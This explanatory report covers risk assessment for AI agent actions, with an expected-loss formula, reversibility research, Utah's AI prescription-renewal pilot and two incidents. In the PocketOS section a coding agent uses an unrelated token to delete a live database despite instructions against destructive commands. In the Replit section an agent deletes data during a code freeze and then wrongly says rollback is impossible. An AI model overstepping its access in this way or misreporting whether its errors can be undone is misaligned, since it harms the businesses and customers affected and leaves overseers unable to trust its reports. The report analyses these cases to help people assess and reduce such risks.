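# Risk assessment for AI-driven actions: reversibility, affected parties and protected health information

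## What it means to assess an AI action before it runs

Risk assessment for AI-driven actions means judging, before an AI system acts, what would happen if the action were wrong. This has become more pressing because AI systems now edit and deploy software, update customer records, book appointments and make payments, as well as answer questions. Some of their mistakes waste a few minutes of someone's time, while others affect a patient who never knew that software was involved in her care. To decide which actions to allow and which to block, a company or hospital needs to know more than the system's error rate.

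An *AI-driven action* is a change in the world that an AI system makes itself, or that follows from its output with little or no human decision in between. An *affected party* is anyone who bears the consequences of the action, whether or not they use the system or know it exists.

### Advice and action

Software acts when it writes a dose into a prescription, whereas suggesting the dose to a doctor is advice, because the doctor still has to write the prescription. An AI system that can act is usually called an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents.

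IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's regulator for digital technology and media, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy, both of which affect how much it can do. The action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do. For example, an agent can damage a database only if it can write to it. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, which shrinks as human involvement grows. At one end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every action. Further along, a person approves only significant steps, such as a payment, or only critical ones, such as deleting a database. At the far end, the agent works without approval, and somebody may audit the results later.

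In practice, advice and action can be hard to separate, because people can approve a recommendation without examining it. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and of alert fatigue among people who must approve a constant stream of requests. Advice that a clerk accepts unread has the same effect as an action. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems that support administrative decisions as well as systems that make them. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes predictions and recommendations along with decisions.

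The distinction between systems that advise and systems that act is still worth keeping, because a person has at least the opportunity to stop an error in advice before it takes effect. An error in an action has to be corrected afterwards, and there may not be much time to do so.

### Probability and severity

The standard way to describe a risk comes from engineering. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), better known as ISO 14971, is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The EU's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words, and IMDA likewise tells organisations to consider likelihood and impact. The ISO standard defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property (including data) or the environment. The injured person may be a patient,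 a user or a bystander.

The standard also distinguishes the stages that lead to harm. Suppose an agent enters a wrong dose in a hospital record. The entry is a *hazard*, a potential source of harm. When a nurse opens the record to prepare an injection, the patient is in a *hazardous situation*. Harm occurs only when the nurse gives the injection, and until then the nurse or a pharmacist can still correct the entry.

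After estimating a risk, a manufacturer compares it with criteria for what it will accept. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk. Even in a field with decades of practice, the firm that sells the device makes the hardest judgement, which is how much risk to accept.

### What probability and severity leave out

Two actions can have the same probability of harm and the same severity and still call for different treatment.

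One reason is consent. A developer who runs an agent on her own code has chosen the risk, and she can watch for trouble and switch the agent off. A patient whose clinic runs an agent on his file may not know that there is anything to refuse. ISO notes that people judge a risk partly by whether exposure seems involuntary or avoidable, or falls on a vulnerable group. The standard treats this as a matter of perception, but it is more than that, since a person who never agreed to a risk also had no occasion to take precautions against it.

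Another factor is how many people one error reaches. A doctor who misreads a guideline repeats the mistake with her own patients, whereas a software flaw repeats wherever the software runs. Errors can also grow along a chain of steps. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps in the supply chain order far too much or too little stock as a result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that Canadian federal departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions, suggests more frequent review for systems that affect many people. Departments complete it when design begins and again before the system goes live, so the assessment covers the system they actually built.

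An assessment should also consider whether anyone would notice a mistake. A software bug often causes a crash or a failed test, but a wrongly refused application looks exactly like a rightly refused one, and the applicant may be the only person who can tell the difference. Speed also makes mistakes harder to detect, as IMDA points out, because agents can make decisions faster than overseers can catch the bad ones.

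Noticing an error helps only within the *recovery window*, the time between a wrong action and the point after which its harm can no longer be undone. For a meeting scheduled on the wrong day, the window lasts until the meeting. For a confidential email sent to a stranger, it lasts until the stranger reads it. *Reversibility* here depends on how likely someone is to notice an error and undo it before it causes lasting harm, and on how much it takes to undo it. An earlier version of the Canadian tool based its scale mainly on reversibility. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described decisions with little impact as "reversible and brief" and those with very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual".

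A case in IMDA's framework shows how a company applied such questions, and how easy it is to answer them too quickly. Dayos, a Singapore-based automation firm, replaced its IT helpdesk software with an agent. Before the launch, the company scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets and requests for access, scored as low-severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

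The scheme is sensible, but the two-week audit protects only against errors that can still be corrected two weeks later. It may not suit access requests, because an administrator can revoke a wrongly granted permission in seconds, but nobody can undo the disclosure of what its holder has already read.

### The expected loss of an action

A short formula puts most of these considerations in one place. The *expected loss* of an action is its average cost from errors, counting both the errors that somebody undoes and those that nobody does:

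expected loss = p × [r × C + (1 − r) × L]

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, and r is the chance that somebody notices the error and undoes it in time. C is the cost of undoing the error, and L is the loss if it stands. The part in square brackets is the average cost of one error, since a share r of errors results in only C and the remaining 1 − r results in L.

The formula fits the ISO definition, with p × (1 − r) as the probability of lasting harm and L as its severity. An assessor could include r in ISO's probability of harm and get the same answer. Keeping r separate helps an organisation with a limited budget decide what to fund, because a more accurate model lowers p, while a backup or a waiting period raises r.

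Two hypothetical examples show how the numbers work, with every kind of harm expressed in money. In the first, a coding agent makes a faulty change to a company's software. In the second, an agent makes a wrong clinical decision about a patient.

| | Coding error | Clinical error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of noticing and undoing it in time (r) | 99% | 30% |
| Cost of undoing it (C) | 200 | 500 |
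| Loss if it stands (L) | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Average cost of one error | 698 | 140,150 |
| Expected loss per action | about 35 | about 1,400 |

The coding agent makes errors five times as often, but the clinical action causes about 40 times as much loss on average. If their error rates were equal, the clinical action would cause about 200 times as much.

Most of the gap comes from r. If the clinical action had the coding agent's 99% chance of recovery and nothing else changed, its expected loss would drop from 1,400 to about 25, which is less than the coding error's. Cutting L to the coding agent's 50,000 instead would reduce the loss only to about 350, and halving the clinical error rate, which might take a lot of engineering, would reduce it to 700. A hospital with these numbers would do better to look first for ways to catch errors while they can still be corrected, including a human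 check wherever the loss it prevents exceeds its cost.

The coding agent's low expected loss also depends heavily on r. If the company's recovery procedures work 90% of the time instead of 99%, the expected loss rises from 35 to about 260. If they do not work at all, it reaches 2,500, well above that of the clinical error. The same nine-point drop in r on the clinical side, from 30% to 21%, would add only about 13%. Overconfidence about recovery therefore does the most damage where recovery seems most certain, so someone should test the backups before an agent relies on them.

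### Why an irreversible choice costs more

The formula assigns a penalty to errors. An irreversible choice can have a further disadvantage, even when it is the best choice given current information, because people can't use what they learn later to change it.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997) restated it in its simplest form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. An owner can develop a tract of wild land in the first of two periods, develop it in the second, or leave it alone. Development is permanent. Until the second period begins, nobody knows what the land will be worth then, either developed or wild.

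Write B₁(1) for the first-period benefit of developing and B₁(0) for the benefit of leaving the land wild. Write B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) for the same benefits in the second period, where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. E means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. Developing now is then worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

and waiting is worth

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

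The maximum is inside the average because the owner who waits learns θ before picking the better use. An analyst who ignores this learning would average first and then pick, which gives max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}. This figure is never higher than the correct one, and the difference between them is the *option value* of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher originally called quasi-option value. Fisher concedes that ignoring option value may look irrational, and says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have done so.

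In an invented example, wild land will be worth 0 in the second period, and developed land will be worth either +100 or −60, with equal chances. Developing now brings +20 on average in that period. An owner who waits will develop only in the good case, for an average of +50. An analyst who ignores learning would value waiting at only 20, so the option value is 30. Developing now makes sense only if it brings at least 30 more than waiting during the first period, but that analyst would go ahead for any gain. This result doesn't require the owner to dislike risk, because the calculation uses plain averages.

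The same reasoning applies to an agent that could erase an old archive tonight or next month. If the archive's former users will answer an enquiry within the month, erasing it tonight makes their answer useless, even though erasing it may well look right given what is known tonight. This problem affects few actions if Anthropic is right that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample appeared irreversible. Their rarity would also make it practical to wait before taking them.

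The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn as conditions for this argument. Without an opportunity to learn, delay gains nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original model also assumes information arrives with time whether or not the owner develops the land. This assumption often fails in medicine, where a doctor may have to give a patient a drug to find out whether they tolerate it. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a stroke patient's scan waits in a queue for a reviewer until the window for recovery has passed. An assessor therefore has to ask whether acting or waiting would close off more options.

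### Where the formula falls short

The inputs are often guesses. A new system has no record from which to estimate p, and r is even harder to estimate because that requires counting errors nobody noticed. ISO's (2020) guidance on the medical device standard has a separate clause for risks whose probability cannot be estimated. For the Canadian questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is prudent for questions about safeguards, since the department earns no credit, but for questions about risk it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it.

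A better approach is to work out how small p would have to be. To match the coding agent's expected loss of 35, the clinical agent in the example could err only about once in 4,000 actions. Testers would need about 12,000 independent cases without an error to support that rate with 95% confidence. Few organisations will have run such a test, and those that have not should hesitate to enter a low p.

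An average also gives little information about how losses cluster. Suppose the clinical agent handles 1,000 patients. If its errors are independent, about ten patients are affected. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 99% chance that nobody is affected and a 1% chance that all 1,000 patients are. The expected loss is about 1.4 million in both cases, but if the shared flaw is present, the actual loss is about 140 million.

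The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the coding example, the company that deploys the agent probably bears most of it, but in the clinical example the patient bears it while the clinic keeps the savings. Suppose the clinic loses only 2,000 of the 200,000, through a complaint or a settlement. Its own expected loss per action is then about 16, less than half that of the coding error, and a manager who counts only the clinic's losses will conclude that the clinical agent is the safer of the two.

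Applying the formula separately to each affected party exposes the problem, because the patient's figure is still nearly 1,400. The formula cannot determine whether the clinic's savings can justify a loss to someone who never agreed to the risk. ISO notes that stakeholders can value the acceptability of a risk differently, and changing p or r will not make those values agree.

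## A coding agent deletes a company's database

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings, payments and fleets. PocketOS got its data back about two days later, after a chaotic weekend for its customers. The deletion would have been easy to undo if the agent had sent the request to the hosting company, Railway, by a different route.

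### The deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Crane, gives the fullest account. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. That afternoon, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the software that developers use for testing. It found that some login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage where a database keeps its files.

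To delete a volume at Railway, a program needs a token, which works like a password. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent deleted the volume with a single command through Railway's API, the interface that programs use to give Railway instructions, and nobody had to confirm the command. The volume held the live data, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

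Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Crane's post says that by then PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, but in the post 30 hours is how long Crane had waited for an answer. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

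Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the main events. The agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. Railway's system carried out the request, as it would have for any program with a valid token.

The two companies disagree about the token and the backups. Crane claims that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane also complains that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Railway did warn in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. Since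 the data was recovered, a copy must have survived somewhere, but PocketOS could neither see nor restore it and had to plan all weekend as if the data were gone.

### The agent's explanation

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. In what he calls a confession, the agent said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had broken its instructions against destructive commands.

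The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes such a reply after the event, based on the record of the conversation and the wording of the question, and the reply may not match the process that led to the command. An angry question also makes an apology more likely. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to take the chatbot's self-reported details "with a grain of salt".

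Some of the agent's reply can be checked. The command exists, and Crane says the rules the agent quoted are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own. The agent's guess about staging can't be checked this way. Its claim that deleting a volume is the most "irreversible action possible" was wrong, because Railway reversed the deletion a few days later. Abdelwahab writes that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something else, but Railway received only the command and had no better evidence of the agent's reasons.

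Crane's main conclusion is that written instructions to a model are advice, and that the limits have to be built into the access tokens and the API. The agent had instructions against destructive actions and deleted the database anyway. That is enough to support his conclusion, whether or not the agent's confession accurately explains why it did so.

### One deletion, two routes

A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard, the website where people manage their projects, had 48 hours to cancel the deletion. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains the process. The system first checks that the person is an administrator, then schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels in that time, the system restores the volume; otherwise it erases it permanently.

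Until the incident, the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so with the dashboard's delay he could probably have cancelled the deletion that afternoon. In the expected-loss formula, r was close to 1 by one route and far lower by the other. The command removed the same data either way, so reversibility depended on the system around the deletion. An assessor who had listed "delete a volume" as reversible because of the dashboard's delay would have been wrong about the API, which was the route the agent took.

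Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway later recovered PocketOS's data after the same command, so the chance of recovery may also have depended on how much effort Railway was willing to make.

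Railway has since closed this gap. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours too, according to Railway's *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups, and he promises to review how customers choose a token's scope.

The new delay applies when a volume is deleted, but the data on it can be lost in other ways. In May, a customer learned that the grace period for deleted volumes does not apply to wiped ones (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). Another customer had lost a business's bookings and financial records to a command inside the database (docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The volume itself was intact, so the delay never started, and according to the reply pinned as the solution, Railway could not reverse individual database commands. The customer pointed out that Railway's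 post about PocketOS had arguably given the impression of more protection than there was.

A delay also helps only if somebody notices in time. If an agent deletes an archive at six on a Friday evening, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. Many agents work where no host provides a delay. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

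### The people who chose none of this

The deletion also affected people who had no part in PocketOS's choice of Cursor and Railway: the car rental firms that used PocketOS, and their customers. According to Crane, customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect vehicles from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newer firms no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

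The recovery window was much shorter for these people than for the data. Railway could still restore the database two days later, but getting a record back on Monday didn't help a customer who had been at the rental desk on Saturday. In the formula, C, the cost of undoing the error, should therefore include what customers lose while they wait as well as the price of restoring a backup.

The firms had no reason to take precautions, such as printing their bookings every night, because by Crane's account they did not know any of this was possible.

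### How software undoes errors

Programmers make mistakes all the time, so they have built many ways to undo them. Each works for a particular kind of error.

*Staged changes* are edits held until someone reviews and applies them. On Railway's dashboard, removing a database has no effect until the user deploys the whole batch. Staging protects against mistakes if people read what they approve, but the agent's API call bypassed it.

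A *transaction* groups several database changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A rollback command can cancel the whole group, but only before the program commits it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a tool that lets agents write to SQLite, a widely used database, and found that the tool commits each change before reporting back to the agent. An agent that notices a mistake in the report therefore can't roll the change back.

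*Version control* keeps a history of a project's files so that a developer can return to an earlier version. The standard system, Git, covers only the files that someone has put into it, which usually excludes a live database. An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague saved a change after the agent had saved its own, so undoing "the last change" removed the colleague's work from the project's current version and left the agent's in place.

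Railway's dashboard uses *soft deletion*, which hides data first and erases it later. As the Railway cases show, this protects data only when the deletion goes through a route that uses it, and only until the delay ends.

*Separate backups* are the last resort when data is deleted, and they have to be stored apart from whatever might fail. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that Google's copies in other regions did not help, and that the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. Backups also have to be recent. Restoring PocketOS's old backup meant losing three months of bookings. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now tells customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was.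 It also warns that only an offsite copy survives the deletion of a volume or project.

Restoring a backup can also destroy good work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second person edit it, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit, which erased the second person's changes every time. A merge, which combines both versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. PocketOS would have faced the same problem with any bookings its customers entered into the old backup before Railway recovered the newer data.

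When nothing can restore the earlier state, a *compensating action* may make up for the error. For example, a shop that charges a customer twice can send a refund. The refund corrects the balance, but it does not undo any harm caused by the days without the money, such as a missed rent payment.

None of these methods can undo a disclosure, such as an email somebody has read or a password a stranger has copied. Waghmare and Sufi account for this in their conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent that acted must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS did not meet the second condition, because a copy existed but only Railway could restore it.

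### A formal measure of reversibility

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, have turned reversibility into a number. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, consider an agent that takes an action a while the world is in a state s. They define the action's degree of reversibility within K steps as

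φ_K(s, a) = sup_π p_π(s ∈ τ_{t+1:t+K+1} | s_t = s, a_t = a)

Here π is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and p_π is the probability of an event if the agent follows that policy. The symbol τ stands for the states the world passes through during the K steps after the action, and sup_π means the highest probability any policy can reach. So φ_K is the chance of getting back to s within K steps if the agent makes the best possible attempt. In a world without randomness, φ_K is always 0 or 1.

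They also define a version for one fixed policy, which measures how likely the agent is to return given how it actually behaves. The two versions can differ greatly. PocketOS's data was recoverable within days under the best policy available to anyone, including Railway's engineers, but the chance that PocketOS alone could fully restore the last three months was close to zero. The r in the expected-loss formula is nearer to the fixed-policy version, because it depends on what people will notice and do. K corresponds to the recovery window.

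The definition leaves out the resources needed for the return and any harm along the way, both of which an assessor needs to consider. It also requires a return to exactly the same state, so someone has to decide what the state includes. PocketOS did return to the same state if that means only the contents of the database, but no policy could have restored a state that also included the customers at the rental desks.

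Calculating φ exactly is usually too hard, so Grinsztajn and colleagues estimate reversibility from the order of events. If the agent only ever sees a whole vase before a broken one, breaking the vase is probably irreversible. They train a program to guess which of two observations came first, and use its guesses to score each action. They prove that this score is at least half the true chance of return under the agent's policy. If an action scores 0.05, for example, that chance is at most 0.10. One of their methods blocks any action that scores below a threshold.

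*Learning to Undo* is more direct. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gives every action a deadline of K steps and records y = 1 if the earlier state comes back in time and y = 0 if it doesn't. It then updates a running estimate Φ:

Φ ← (1 − α)Φ + αy

The number α is the weight of the newest result. With α = 0.1, one failure to return lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.45.

These methods suit simulations and games, where an agent can break the same vase a thousand times. A company can't repeatedly delete its live database to measure how often it can be recovered. The running estimate also doesn't distinguish an action that nobody can undo from one that the agent has never tried to undo, because the agent records only zeros in both cases.

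### Undo for language-model agents

Work on undo for language-model agents has grown quickly in 2025 and 2026, but much of it deals with the easier half of the problem, restoring the agent's own context (the text and information it is working with). *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates this context from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but only some changes to the world can be reversed.

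Several systems restore the agent or its workspace. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's whole long-term memory at every change, so a user can ask for an earlier one in plain language, but it does not undo effects on outside services. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and working environment and keeps a memory of the failed attempt. The tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lets an agent abandon a bad approach and return to an earlier state with a note on what went wrong. These systems help when an agent has spent an hour on the wrong fix, but they would not have helped PocketOS.

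Undoing effects on the outside world is much rarer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found any form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects, such as payments and deletions, in fewer still. The usual approach is to plan compensating actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, SagaLLM, which prepares them while building the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. Planning these actions beforehand, rather than improvising them afterwards, lets a developer discover, before the agent does any damage, that no compensating action exists.

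Waghmare and Sufi propose that before an agent runs, developers label every tool it can use. Their scheme has five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples come from tools they tested.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Viewing pending edits in Git | Act |
| R1 | Earlier state can be restored exactly | Saving a change in Git | Act, then notify |
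| R2 | A further action makes up for it at a known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing Git's list of changes to save | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nothing can undo or make up for it | Writing to a database | Never act alone |

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools. Of the 203 that change something, 115, or 57%, fell into R4. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic looked at what agents did, while Waghmare and Sufi counted what tools could do at their broadest, and agents may rarely use the dangerous ones. A label can also be too harsh. In their tests, Waghmare and Sufi used a saved copy of the old values to reverse a database write that the scheme puts in R4.

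The labels are also less certain than they appear in the table. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with the help of AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 of them, and most of his other ratings were higher than the drafts. The disagreements were partly about who would carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change. Those facts depend on where a company installs the tool, so they can't be determined from a label that comes with it.

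### When an agent is wrong about undo

An incident at Replit shows the problem with asking an agent whether its action can be undone. Replit is a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that in July 2025 Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change anything.

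Lemkin then asked about recovery. According to his posts, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent replied that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, said that a rollback covers database changes, so checking it would have been more reliable than asking the agent.

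The PocketOS agent apparently made the opposite error. If its explanation is accurate, it assumed that a deletion would stay within the test environment, which made a dangerous action look safe. The Replit error could have led Lemkin to give up while recovery was still possible. On a system with a 48-hour delay, a user who believes that recovery is impossible may let the time run out.

People misjudged reversibility in these cases too. Crane did not know what his token could do, and he believed his newest usable backup was three months old. A company can test whether deletions are reversible by having someone delete a test volume through every route open to the agent, using the agent's own token, and then try to recover it.

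## An AI system renews prescriptions in Utah

In October 2025 Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system is owned by Doctronic, a New York start-up that runs an AI health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Utah normally reserves renewals for licensed professionals, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule so a company can test an AI product. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title.

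In the results published so far from Utah's pilot, a doctor had to approve each of the AI system's renewals before it reached a pharmacy. When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described it as working without physician involvement, which was the eventual plan. At this stage the system gives advice, and its renewals will become AI-driven actions only when it can send them to a pharmacy itself.

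### What the system can renew

A patient proves her identity and uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The software compares the photo with data from Surescripts, a network that shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks how well the drug is working, whether she has side effects, allergies or new health problems, and whether she takes other medicines. If it finds no reason for concern, it recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days of the same drug. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

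The original list had 192 entries, from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to drugs for depression, heart failure and blood clots. The list excludes controlled substances (drugs that people may abuse, such as opioids), injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

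Despite the exclusion for laboratory tests, the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, which lower cholesterol. The office notes in the memorandum that kidney tests matter for metformin and liver tests for statins. It also proposed that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file before a renewal.

The system has to pass a case to a doctor, which the agreement calls escalation, in several situations:

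- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The information conflicts, or the case falls outside the clinical guidelines.
- The case is more complex than a set threshold allows.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any AI renewal back to one of Doctronic's doctors. However, if the software can't read the label or match the name on it, it turns the patient away and gives them an email address for technical support.

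### How much checking comes first

The agreement set out three phases. In phase 1, a doctor would check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. In phase 2, the system would send renewals for the next 1,000 patients itself, and doctors would review every renewal afterwards. In phase 3, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

The office has since made the first step stricter. Doctors must now check 250 renewals in each group of medications, and a group moves to phase 2 only with the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of hay fever tablets could have qualified blood thinners for phase 2.

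Even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. The groups are also broad. If they match the nine classes in the original list, the cardiovascular group contains about 40 drugs, so doctors would see an average of six renewals of each before the system could renew all of them alone. They might never see a renewal for a rarely prescribed drug.

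The pilot was still in phase 1 when the state published results from the first five months. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The office can grant up to two one-year extensions, but in November its FAQ still described any continuation as a decision for the office to make. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that month that the state had kept the pilot despite criticism.

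Utah has approved other clinical pilots. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that the state announced in October, including another refill service and one from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. Unlike Doctronic's system, Nolla's can choose a new drug, but it can prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. That limit fits the office's stated rule that it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer does more harm and is harder to undo, though blood thinners fit the rule less well.

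### What the accuracy figures measure

Doctronic's best-known figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which it cites in the agreement. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first choice of diagnosis matched in 81%. Both of Doctronic's co-founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription, because the doctor has to work out what is wrong today rather than what has changed since the drug was first prescribed.

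The state's results are closer to the task. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
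| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Found this too cautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most, because in phase 2 they would have gone to a pharmacy before any doctor saw them. They were not necessarily errors, since the missing laboratory result might have been normal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, in an update after about three months, rated the risk in the reported disagreements from none to "minor-to-moderate". The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

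That is encouraging, but the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a hospital stay and the AI didn't ask about it, the AI and the doctor might both wrongly approve the renewal because neither knew about the stay. To find such errors, someone would have to compare a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

Doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommended renewals. For pilots like Nolla's, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before a company can apply for lighter review. Doctronic's original agreement uses how often doctors agree with the AI as a benchmark but sets no required percentage.

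There is little independent evidence. An outside team tried to trick the system and found weaknesses that a determined user might exploit. The office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard limits prevent the system from supplying controlled substances. An independent evaluation has begun. In its three-month update, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

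Nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the office by then. This is weak evidence of how the system would perform alone, because a doctor had checked every renewal. Doctronic also only has to report harm it becomes aware of.

### One wrong renewal, from issue to discovery

A hypothetical 74-year-old woman takes apixaban to prevent strokes. Last week a hospital stopped the drug because her stomach was bleeding, but she misunderstood the instructions and now asks Doctronic to renew it. The prescription still looks active in Surescripts, a gap the office acknowledges in its memorandum. In this scenario, the pilot has reached phase 2, her answers don't reveal the bleed, and the system sends a 90-day renewal to her pharmacy.

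| Stage | What can still help | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A doctor cancels the prescription | Nothing yet |
| Dispensing | The pharmacist asks questions and contacts a doctor | Nothing yet |
| First dose | Someone tells her to stop | Her exposure until the drug clears |
| Effect | A hospital treats the bleeding | Any lasting damage to her body |
| Discovery | Doctors correct her record and check other patients | Any lasting damage to her body |

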